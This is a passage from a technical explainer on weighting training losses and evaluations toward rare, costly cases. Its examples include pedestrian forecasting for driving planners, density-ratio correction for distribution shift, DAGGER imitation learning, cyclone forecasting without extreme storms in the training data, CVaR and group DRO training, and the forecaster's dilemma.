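McAllister and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, on 100 drives along a 200-metre road that pedestrians sometimes crossed. The table compares six ways of producing the forecasts.

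| Forecasts | Collisions | Mean forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with equal weights | 11 | 2.09 m |
| Trained only on the error in the car's controls | 14 | 3.48 m |
| Weighted by the planner's gradient | 4 | 1.98 m |
| Weighted by the average change in controls | 7 | 2.29 m |
| Weighted by the largest change in controls | 1 | 2.14 m |
| Sampled from the pedestrians' true behaviour | 2 | 1.58 m |

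Weighting by the largest change cut collisions from 11 to 1, although forecast error rose slightly and the car drove about 5% slower. That drop is probably not due to chance in the drives, but the difference between 1 and 4 could be. Training only on the error in the controls did worst. Most forecasts don't affect the controls, so this loss may have given the model too little to learn from, as regret often does. McAllister and colleagues also tried weights from an attention mechanism, which learns how much each pedestrian influences the car's path. With another type of network, these weights reduced collisions only from 11 to 9.

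More recent studies also find that forecast error is a poor guide to driving quality. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) connected several forecasting models to two planners and tested the combinations in a simulator. More accurate models didn't always lead to better driving, and in some cases models with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well or better. Consistency from one forecast to the next also mattered, but standard benchmarks require only one forecast per scene. The right weights also depend on the planner. One of the two planners used only the most probable path for each road user, so errors in the less probable paths couldn't affect it.

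*Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes a score for predicted paths. A classifier sets the relative weights of accuracy and variety in the score based on how the vehicles in a scene interact. This score correlated better with driving results than forecast error did.

When a model plans the car's own path, engineers often measure how far the plan is from the path a human driver took. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports that this measure can be misleading. Plans from simulated drives that ended in a collision had a median distance of 1.2 metres from the human path, compared with 2.0 metres for plans from completed drives. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), newer planners increasingly add traffic-rule costs or learned scores to compensate for the limits of a pure distance loss.

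Engineers can also leave the model as it is and correct its plans afterwards. The system in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) generates several variants of each plan and rejects those that pass too close to where it expects other road users to be. On 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97 while average route completion rose from 56% to 72%. Adjusted for the higher completion rate, collisions fell by about a third.

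### Testing where decisions matter

Testers can also use weights on states to choose which states to test. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) start with a model that gives the probability of every next state. For each action in a state, they calculate the highest probability of staying safe that can still be achieved after taking it. They rank states by the difference in this probability between the best and worst actions. This difference is a value gap with safety in place of reward.

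They then check which actions the policy takes in the highest-ranked states, fix those actions in the model and recalculate. Each round gives two estimates for every state, one for a policy that acts as safely as possible in untested states and one for a policy that acts as dangerously as possible there. If a state meets the safety requirement even under the more dangerous policy, they can declare it safe without further tests.

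In a small grid world with lava and slippery tiles, checking 33 actions was enough to classify all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. Picking states at random required checking almost all of them. For a simulated drone with 25,517 states, the ranking cut the time from about 30 minutes to less than five. The drone's designers had built its policy specifically to be safe, but at the highest noise setting the method found 775 states in which the policy was unsafe even though safe behaviour was possible.

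A skiing game had about 2.2 million states, so Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but it can miss an unsafe action in an untested state.

### When the weights are wrong

All these weights come from a value function, a simulator or a model of the environment, any of which may be least accurate in rare states. For example, the value function that Wang, Fan and Huang learned for their grid world gave misleading weights. VIPER has a similar weakness when the original network has no value function. In that case it uses the logarithm of the network's probability for each action, so the gap measures how strongly the network prefers one action rather than how much harm the others do. If the network never learned what to do in a rare, dangerous state, the gap there may be close to zero.

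McAllister and colleagues' weights depend on the forecasting model they are meant to improve. If a recorded pedestrian steps into the road and the model doesn't predict it, the planner's output changes and the weight is large. But if no recorded pedestrian does this and the model never predicts it, the weight is zero, however dangerous such a step would be.

Corso and colleagues' method calculates risk using the ordinary detector's errors, but a better detector makes different ones. Engineers could recalculate the risks after training and repeat the process. The method also assumes that errors depend only on the current state, which rules out perception systems that combine information over time. Corso and colleagues say their method gives no safety guarantee. Pranger and colleagues' method does, but only if the model of the environment is right. If the model leaves out a hazard, neither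 the ranking nor the guarantee accounts for it.

A wrong weight can do more damage in sampling than in the loss. Suppose a simulator underestimates how fast an aircraft can climb. It may then classify some collisions as unavoidable when timely detection would prevent them. Those states get a weight near zero, so sampling by risk draws almost no training images from them. If the risk is only an extra term in the loss, the ordinary loss still penalizes errors in those states. Engineers who sample by risk could get similar protection by drawing, say, a fifth of the images uniformly, which would reduce the number of images from high-risk states by at most a fifth.

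## Distribution shift

Engineers often train a model on data that differ from the data it will be used on. A hospital might build a stroke risk score from its own patients' records and share it with a clinic where most patients are older. The average error at the hospital is then a poor estimate of the average error at the clinic, because the hospital average gives older patients too little weight.

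A density ratio can correct for this. Let p_train(x) be the frequency of input x in the training data, p_use(x) its frequency in use, and L(x) the model's expected loss at x. Then

Σ p_train(x) · [p_use(x) / p_train(x)] · L(x) = Σ p_use(x) · L(x)

The left side is the weighted average loss over the training data, and the right side is the average loss when the model is in use. Shimodaira introduced this correction in 2000 for covariate shift, in which only the frequencies of the inputs change.

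The equation depends on two conditions. First, L(x) must be the same on both sides, so inputs and outcomes must be related in the same way in training and in use. If patients of the same age and blood pressure have more strokes at the clinic than at the hospital, no weighting of the hospital's data will reveal the difference. Second, every input that occurs in use must also be possible in training. If the hospital never admits children, the left side has no term for them, however many the clinic treats.

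Sometimes the outcomes change in frequency, as when a disease becomes more common in an epidemic while its symptoms stay the same. The right weight for an example is then the frequency of its class where the model is used, divided by the frequency of that class in training. Kimura and Hino describe a 2018 method by Lipton and colleagues that estimates these ratios without knowing who is ill among the new cases. Suppose 1% of the people in the training data are ill, and a classifier flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. If it flags 13.5% of people during the epidemic, about 5% must be ill, because 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10% = 13.5%. The ill therefore get a weight of 5 and the healthy a weight of 0.96.

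Ratios for inputs are harder to estimate, since an input may have hundreds of features. One approach is to choose weights that give the training data the same averages as the new data for features such as age and blood pressure, but matching a few averages doesn't guarantee the right ratio. Kimura and Hino report that estimates get much worse when the two distributions are far apart. In 2020, Rhodes and colleagues proposed building a chain of intermediate datasets and multiplying the ratios between neighbours.

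### What large weights cost

Even exact ratios make an estimate noisier. If the losses are independent and each has variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² · Σw²/(Σw)². An unweighted average of n losses has variance σ²/n, so the weighted sample is worth only

(Σw)² / Σw²

unweighted examples. This number is the effective sample size. Suppose 1% of 10,000 examples have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1. The weights add up to 19,900 and their squares to 1,009,900, so the sample is worth about 392 examples. The 100 heavy examples carry half of the total weight, and their noise dominates the result.

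The effective sample size falls quickly as the shift grows. If a feature has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its average in use is m higher than in training, the effective sample size is about n · e^(−m²). For 10,000 examples, that is about 3,700 when m is 1, 180 when m is 2, and 1 when m is 3. Small shifts in many features add up. If 20 independent features each shift by half a standard deviation, the effective sample size of 10,000 examples is about 67.

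Engineers can reduce the noise by shrinking the largest weights. Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit. Flattening, which Shimodaira also proposed, raises each ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1. A third method divides p_use(x) by the mixture (1 − λ)·p_train(x) + λ·p_use(x), so no weight exceeds 1/λ. All three introduce bias because the weighted average no longer equals the loss in use.

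Suppose the average loss is 1 on the heavily weighted examples and 0.1 on the others. The true loss in use is then 0.55.

| Weight on the heavy examples | Their share of the total weight | Effective sample size | Estimated loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 9% | 5,970 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 23% | 1,666 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 50% | 392 | 0.55 |

Clipping at 10 and flattening with λ = 0.5 both give the second row. If individual losses vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, the full weights give a standard error of only 0.05, which is too small to justify accepting a bias of 0.37. With 100 examples, one of them heavily weighted, the standard error would be 0.5, and clipping at 10 would reduce the typical error to about 0.39 despite the bias.

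Engineers can choose λ by comparing candidate models on held-out training data, multiplying each held-out loss by its density ratio. In theory this weighted estimate is almost unbiased. But Kimura and Hino cite 2016 experiments by Kouw and Loog in which weighted estimates were consistently too low. This can happen when a few very rare inputs have very large weights, since most samples contain none of them.

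As described earlier, the correction matters little when the model can represent the true relation between inputs and outcomes, and its effect can fade when a large network trains for a long time.

### Shift that a policy causes

A policy's actions affect which states it reaches. Engineers often train a driving policy by imitation learning, in which the policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. A good driver rarely drifts towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back. Once the policy has drifted, it is in an unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

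Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy departs from the expert's action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Over T steps, the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to

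T² · ε

The first mistake can occur at any of T steps, with a probability of at most about ε at each step, and it can spoil up to T remaining steps.

In some problems, errors do grow this fast. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts a sequence one output at a time. In training, the model receives the correct previous output, but in use it receives its own. The formula for expected mistakes describes a sequence in which one mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake cancels it. With an error rate of 0.1%, it gives 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200. If mistakes did not affect later outputs, the expected number in 100 steps would be 0.1.

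Density ratios can't solve this problem. They could put more weight on the recorded states the policy visits most often, but the recordings may not include the states that follow a mistake.

DAGGER, from which VIPER took its training loop, collects the missing examples by having the expert label the states that the policy itself reaches. After each round, engineers retrain the policy on all the examples so far, including the expert's own runs. With enough rounds, the extra cost of the best policy found is at most about

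u · T · ε

plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest error that any available policy achieves on all the collected states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the car has gone over a cliff, no expert can help. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the bound grows with T² again.

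Ross and colleagues tested DAGGER on a racing game in which the track floats in space. A simple controller learned to steer by copying a human player. Recording more of the human's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAGGER added one lap per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so its examples never showed how to get free of one. With ordinary imitation, Mario therefore often got stuck against obstacles. With DAGGER, he travelled about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units in an average stage, much further than with ordinary imitation. The gain was small in reading handwritten words letter by letter, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. Earlier mistakes matter less in that task because they affect only the part of the input that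 describes the previous letter.

### Repeating the scenes that end in a crash

Collecting corrections for a real car while a poor policy drives it is slow and expensive. *CW-ERM* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulator to decide which recorded scenes need more weight. The method trains a first policy on human driving and stops training early. It then runs that policy through the training scenes in the simulator and records which ones end in a crash. It trains a new policy on a dataset that repeats the crash scenes up to 50 times. The simulator only has to detect crashes, so the method doesn't need a gradient of the collision count.

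The data came from streets in San Francisco and Palo Alto, with 180 hours for training and 60 for testing. The table shows the number of test scenes with each kind of collision.

| Training | Front | Side | Rear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving only | 67 | 97 | 114 |
| Random shifts added | 14 | 55 | 34 |
| Random shifts, front-collision scenes repeated | 9 | 52 | 38 |
| Random shifts, side-collision scenes repeated | 11 | 47 | 31 |

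The random shifts change the car's position, heading and speed in some of the training examples. They reduced collisions far more than repeating scenes did, probably because they add states that the human driver never reached, while repetition only gives existing scenes more weight. Front collisions fell further, from 14 (95% interval 8 to 24) to 9 (5 to 17), but chance could explain much of that drop. Rear collisions are a less reliable measure because the other cars in the simulator follow their recorded paths and can't brake.

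On the validation data, side collisions fell until the scenes appeared 50 times, then rose with more repetition. Kumar and colleagues' factor depends on whether the first policy crashed in a scene, not on how often such scenes occur in use, so it is closer to a decision weight than to the density ratio they compare it to. They have not tested the policy on a real car.

### Events missing from the data

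A weight multiplies the loss on examples in the training data. If the data contain no example of an event, the weight engineers choose for that event has no effect on training.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the world's weather six hours ahead and feeds each forecast back in as the next input. From the training data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every sample in which the air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For a control set, they removed the same number of samples at random but kept all the strong cyclones. They trained five networks on each set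 and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, which they defined as storms below 970 hectopascals.

The networks trained on strong cyclones forecast the test storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. For the networks trained without strong cyclones, the typical forecast barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When the forecast began after a storm had already passed the 988-hectopascal threshold, these networks predicted that it would weaken. The smaller amount of training data did not cause these errors, since the control set gave about the same results as the full data.

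For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from networks trained on the full data reached Category 5, while all 255 from networks trained without strong cyclones stayed above 980 hectopascals. Anyone relying on the second set would have expected a moderate storm. Average error did not reveal this failure, because the networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones.

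It isn't always obvious whether an event is missing from the training data. The reduced data still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these form differently, have a weaker link between pressure and wind, and did not help the networks. Strong cyclones in another ocean did help. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the networks still forecast that storms there would intensify, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hectopascals. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, these networks did about as well as those trained on the full data. In a later article on the study, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention that other AI weather models can also forecast extreme rain that is new to a region but common elsewhere.

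The experiment covers one fairly old model and one kind of weather. Retraining such a model many times is expensive, and several later studies instead test existing models on record-breaking weather. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 papers and concludes that physics-based models still forecast such weather better, although the evidence is narrow.

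Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that much of this evidence comes from AI models that give a single forecast. A model that minimises squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, so it underestimates extremes even if it can extrapolate. They tested four AI systems that produce many possible forecasts. These beat a leading physics-based system on heat and cold records at almost every lead time, but their advantage on wind shrank for more extreme records. However, the records were local, and a temperature that is unprecedented in one place may be ordinary in another. The results are therefore compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, whose networks could also use storms from elsewhere.

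Tropical cyclones remain difficult to forecast even when the training data include strong ones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested newer AI systems on 178 cyclones. The two systems adapted for operational use predicted the paths of most storms better than the physics-based system did, but still tended to underestimate peak winds.

In a later test, described in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate complete rainstorms over southeast Texas. They removed the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. This result is more hopeful, but the task was easier in one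 respect. The model received the storm's first hours of rain and an instruction to generate an extreme storm, whereas FourCastNet had to predict from the weather alone that a storm would become extreme.

Sun and colleagues say that weighted losses can help with events that are rare in the training data, but not with events that are absent from it. For absent events, they suggest adding synthetic examples. A physics-based model can produce these through rare-event sampling, which runs many simulations and repeatedly copies the ones that seem to be heading towards the event. A fast AI model can help to pick which simulations to copy, and *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) develops this approach with a simplified climate model.

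Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, alter real storms instead. They made small changes to a weather model's starting conditions for Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The model then produced a storm that turned west like Hurricane Sandy, with a pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. They list synthetic training data among the method's possible uses.

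Weights become useful again once such examples exist. As with any critical cases added to a training set, a density ratio has to correct for their number before a decision weight is applied. Finding the right ratio requires estimating how often a storm that nobody has yet observed would occur. Rare-event sampling can provide this estimate because the algorithm can track how much more often it produces the storm than ordinary simulation would, but the estimate is only as accurate as the physics-based model.

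## Training against tail risk

To set a decision weight, engineers must know beforehand which errors are costly. If they don't, they can train a model to do better on whichever cases it currently handles worst. The usual measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. (Some papers use α for the remaining fraction, so that α = 0.99 refers to the worst 1%.)

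Suppose two models, A and B, each handle 1,000 cases.

| | Loss on each of 990 cases | Loss on each of 10 cases | Average loss | CVaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 5 | 0.149 | 5 |
| Model B | 0.13 | 3 | 0.159 | 3 |

Model A has the lower average loss, but model B has the lower CVaR for any α from 1% to about 67%. An older measure, value at risk, is the loss that a chosen share of cases doesn't exceed. At 99%, it is 0.10 for model A and 0.13 for model B. It favours model A because it doesn't depend on how large the losses are in the remaining 1% of cases.

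The worst cases change as the model learns, which makes CVaR awkward to minimise directly. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, solved this problem for investment portfolios with the formula

CVaR = min over t of t + E[(loss − t)₊] / α

where (loss − t)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds t, or zero if it doesn't. For model A and α = 0.01, setting t to 0 gives 0.149/0.01 = 14.9, setting it to 0.1 gives 5, and setting it to 6 gives 6. The minimum is 5, which any t between 0.1 and 5 achieves. The smallest of these values is the value at risk. A training program can therefore adjust t together with the model's parameters, without first sorting the cases.

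CVaR is also the highest weighted average loss an adversary can produce by assigning importance weights that average 1 and never exceed 1/α. The adversary's best choice is to put the maximum weight on the worst fraction α of cases and zero on the rest. With 1,000 cases and α = 1%, the ten worst cases get a weight of 100 each. If the weights are read as density ratios, a low CVaR means the average loss stays low under any distribution shift that makes no case more than 100 times as common.

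Minimising CVaR is a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimises the highest expected loss over a set of possible distributions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) warn in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that using a very broad set can optimise a model for implausible distributions. They use a narrower set, in which only the proportions of known groups can change.

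### The worst group

The highest expected loss over all mixtures of groups is the average loss of the worst group, so group DRO minimises

max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

The training program keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it raises the weights of groups with high losses and then updates the model using the weighted loss.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this on datasets in which a misleading clue usually predicts the right answer. In Waterbirds, most water birds in the 4,795 training images appear in front of water, and only 56 images show one on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table shows accuracy on the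 worst group of test examples.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, until the network fits the data | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, until the network fits the data | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Average loss, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Without early stopping, group DRO helped only on Waterbirds. As with fixed weights, the effect fades once a network fits every training example, because every group's loss approaches zero and no group is clearly the worst. Early stopping leaves some training errors, and the training objective affects which ones remain. Training on average loss left high error on the smallest groups, while group DRO kept their error lower. A very strong L2 penalty, 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength, also worked on the two image datasets but not on MultiNLI.

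Even with the strong penalty, small groups did worse on new images than on training images. The gap in accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

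Fixed weights can't always replace distributionally robust optimization (DRO). When the loss is convex, some choice of weights leads to the same model as DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the DRO problem first. This result doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

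### Too few examples in the tail

Engineers usually train a network on small random batches of examples. If α is 1% and a batch has 32 examples, about 72% of batches contain none of the worst 1%. Such a batch changes the threshold t but not the model. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) proves that some CVaR problems are equivalent to ordinary learning problems in which only a fraction α of the examples carries information. In such a problem, when α is 1%, only about 100 of 10,000 examples carry information.

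Using more losses at each step can make estimates steadier. The method in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) calculates CVaR from the full sample of losses instead of small batches. Where possible, it also fits a distribution to the losses above a high threshold, so the estimate depends less on a few extreme values.

Another way is to produce more high-loss examples. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Informative Samples for Risk-Averse Fine-Tuning of Downstream Tasks*, start with a trained model and a diffusion model, which can generate new inputs resembling its training data. They steer the diffusion model to produce each input in proportion to its frequency times the trained model's loss on it, so an input with ten times the average loss appears ten times as often as usual. To compensate, they multiply that input's contribution to the CVaR formula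 by a tenth. This factor is a density ratio, so training still minimises the CVaR of the original distribution, but with less noise.

The first test of the method used artificial data with three clusters, which contained 98.9%, 1% and 0.1% of the cases. Each training set had 200 examples, so an ordinary sample would usually contain nothing from the smallest cluster. The average loss on the worst 1% of cases was 0.355 after ordinary training, 0.352 after CVaR training on ordinary samples and 0.072 after CVaR training on high-loss samples.

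The second test used wireless channel data, which describe how radio signals travel between a transmitter and a receiver. One device has to compress this description and send it to the other. The table gives the squared error after decompression, in thousandths.

| Training | Worst 1% | Worst 5% | Worst 10% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2.22 | 1.44 | 1.10 | 0.38 |
| CVaR, ordinary samples | 2.21 | 1.44 | 1.12 | 0.38 |
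| CVaR, high-loss samples | 2.10 | 1.39 | 1.07 | 0.39 |

Changing only the loss made almost no difference, and two other robust losses did worse than ordinary training on the worst 1%. Training on the high-loss samples reduced the error on that 1% by about 5%. The hardest of these samples were more difficult to compress than any of 80,000 ordinary samples.

Compression suits this method because the correct output is the input itself, whereas a generated X-ray would also need a correct diagnosis. The diffusion model learned from simulated channel data, so it may not produce difficult conditions that the simulator leaves out.

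### High losses that don't deserve more weight

Some losses are high because the label is wrong or the outcome was unpredictable. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical to a model, and the records list 10 of them as ill. Predicting a 1% risk for everyone gives the lowest average log loss, but the loss on each of the ten ill patients is 4.6. Predicting 50% for everyone lowers the CVaR of the worst 1% to 0.69, because every patient then has that loss, but the prediction is badly calibrated. An outcome weight of 99 would have the same effect, but CVaR training produces it even if the ten records are errors.

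Groups reduce this problem because a few wrong labels have little effect on the average loss of a large group, though they matter more in a group of 56 images. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, note that Waterbirds is known to contain wrong labels. Group DRO can also focus on a group whose outcomes are hard to predict. If no model can get that group's loss below 0.6, reducing another group's loss from 0.5 to 0.1 doesn't lower the maximum group loss.

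DORO, which Zhai and colleagues proposed in 2021, ignores the highest losses when it calculates the tail average. This removes many mislabeled examples but can also remove the rare cases that the method should protect. DORO was one of the two robust losses that did worse than ordinary training on the wireless data.

A large prediction loss may also do no harm to the decision. The earlier forecast of (2, 30), for example, was far off but led to the right route. CVaR training on squared error would prioritize this forecast over one with a tiny error that led to the wrong route.

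*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) therefore minimises the CVaR of regret. The method multiplies the gradient of a decision-focused loss, such as SPO+, by a weight that is larger for examples with more regret. The weights change smoothly, so examples outside the tail still contribute to training. The paper reports much lower tail regret on problems where the plans that do best on average are not the ones that do best in the tail. At decision time, the model still makes a single forecast and an ordinary solver picks the plan.

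A decision-maker doesn't always want low tail regret. In one of the paper's examples, route A always takes 30 minutes, while route B takes 40 minutes on 90% of days and 5 minutes on the other 10%, when a fast tunnel is open.

| | Average time | Time on worst 10% of days | Average regret | Regret on worst 10% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 30 | 30 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Route B | 36.5 | 40 | 9 | 10 |

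Only the last column favours route B. A traveller who minimised tail regret would lose 10 minutes on nine days out of ten to save 25 minutes on the tenth. For an ambulance service, the CVaR of travel time seems a better objective.

### Forecasting solar particle storms

The weights in CVaR depend on the model's losses, but engineers can also base weights on how rare an outcome is. *Highly Imbalanced Regression with Tabular Data in SEP and Other Applications* (Moukpe, Chan and Zhang, 2025) uses this approach to forecast bursts of fast protons from the Sun, which can harm astronauts and damage equipment. In one of the paper's datasets, only 1.14% of cases are strong increases in proton intensity.

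Their method, CISIR, has three parts. The first is a weight on each squared error,

(1 − dᵏ)^(1/k)

where d is how common the outcome is relative to the most common one, and k controls how sharply the weight rises for rare outcomes. The second is an extra loss term that penalises a low correlation between predictions and outcomes. The third is a way of building batches. It sorts the examples by outcome, divides them into equal groups and puts one example from each group into every batch.

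The table compares the average absolute error of CISIR and DenseLoss on the dataset in which strong increases make up 1.14% of examples. DenseLoss is an earlier method whose weights decrease linearly as outcomes become more common.

| Method | All cases | Strong increases |
|---|---|---|
| DenseLoss | 0.071 | 0.626 |
| CISIR | 0.184 | 0.441 |

CISIR reduced the error on strong increases by 30% but made the overall error 2.6 times as large. At these figures, it is better only if an error on a strong increase is more than about 55 times as harmful as an equal error on another case. That may well be true of a warning system for astronauts. Moukpe and colleagues judge methods by the mean of the two errors, which favours CISIR on four of their five datasets.

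The best value of k varied from 0.01 to 2.4 and had no clear relationship with how unbalanced the data were. On the dataset in the table it was 0.01. With that value, the formula gives an outcome twice as common as the rarest one only about 1/1,700 of the rarest one's weight, so the squared error depends on very few examples. This probably explains why removing the correlation term, which counts all cases equally on this dataset, raised the mean of the two errors from 0.313 to 1.160.

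Using ordinary random batches raised the mean only to 0.333. Each batch had 2,400 examples, so a random batch would almost always include some strong increases. The sorted batches probably helped by spreading the most extreme cases more evenly across batches.

### Robust training or simple rebalancing

Group DRO takes more effort than giving every group the same total weight. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two, tuning the L2 penalty and the stopping time for each. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

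| Data | Average loss | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

On the two image datasets, equal weights achieved almost 90% of the improvement. On MultiNLI, they slightly worsened performance on the worst group, perhaps because they don't account for some groups being harder to learn than others.

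On Waterbirds, group DRO's extra gain for the worst group came with more errors in the other groups. Suppose the worst group is also the smallest, with about 12 of every 1,000 birds. Over those 1,000 birds, group DRO makes about 0.4 fewer errors in the smallest group than equal weights would, and about 16 more in the other groups. It is worth using only if an error in the smallest group is at least about 40 times as harmful as an error elsewhere. On the other two datasets, group DRO did at least as well as equal weights on both measures.

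Later work further supports rebalancing, especially when it changes the data instead of the loss. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2020 finding by Sagawa and colleagues that, in very large networks, deleting majority-group examples can protect the minority group where giving the minority more weight fails. Another method takes less compute because it retrains only the last layer of a trained network, on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Hill and colleagues found that most of this method's success comes from the balance of the set. Retraining on a set with the same imbalance as the original data brought no improvement.

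Two studies disagree on whether group DRO works better than balanced last-layer retraining. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), balanced last-layer retraining did better than group DRO, and a method that learns a separate weight for each example outperformed both. This method used fewer group labels than group DRO, but it beat balanced last-layer retraining by an average of only one percentage point in worst-group accuracy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected models better than balanced last-layer retraining. Most of its training sets had only 800 examples, and group DRO took longer to train. On one dataset, group DRO also reduced accuracy on the majority groups.

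*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) reports that group DRO can put nearly all its weight on a single hard group when the dataset is small and the weights change quickly. One group in that study, women with a particular type of lung cancer, had only five training scans. The study added a penalty that pulls the group weights back towards equality, which makes the method a compromise between group DRO and simple rebalancing.

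## Measuring error on rare events

People often judge whether a model has improved on rare events by looking only at the occasions when one happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this rewards forecasters for predicting disaster every time. Suppose storms come on 10 of 100 days. One forecaster warns of a storm every day, and another warns on 12 days, including eight of the 10 storm days. Judged on storm days alone, the first forecaster does better, despite raising 90 false alarms while the second raises four.

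They reproduced this in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Only a third of the variance was predictable. The perfect forecast uses everything anyone could know in advance. The uninformed forecast is always 0, and the extremist forecast adds 2.5 to the perfect one.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
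| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Even the perfect forecast was far too low for the largest outcomes. When an outcome was 2.1, for instance, the perfect forecast averaged 0.7. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same bias in a shop whose managers question the forecast after strawberries sell out by midday. If they check only such days, even well-calibrated forecasts look too low. The dilemma disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because an honest forecast is then close to the outcome even in extreme cases.

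### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

Ignoring ordinary days is an extreme case of weighting errors by the observed outcome. With such weights, the forecast with the lowest expected error is no longer the true probability, just as when a model is trained with weights on outcomes. If a storm has a true probability of 10% and the squared error counts nine times as much on storm days, a forecast of 50% scores best. If ordinary days don't count at all, a forecast of 100% scores best, whatever the true probability.

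The problem affects every proper scoring rule, the kind of score that rewards honest forecasts. Let S(F, y) be such a score for forecast F and outcome y, g(y) the true density of the outcomes, and w(y) the weight. The expected weighted score is

∫ w(y) · g(y) · S(F, y) dy = W · ∫ h(y) · S(F, y) dy, with h(y) = w(y) · g(y)/W

where W is the average weight. The right side is the ordinary expected score, times a constant, in a world where outcomes follow h instead of g. Since S is proper, the forecaster minimises it by reporting h, which exaggerates the heavily weighted outcomes.

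Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan proposed a way round this in 2011. They started from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole forecast distribution with the outcome:

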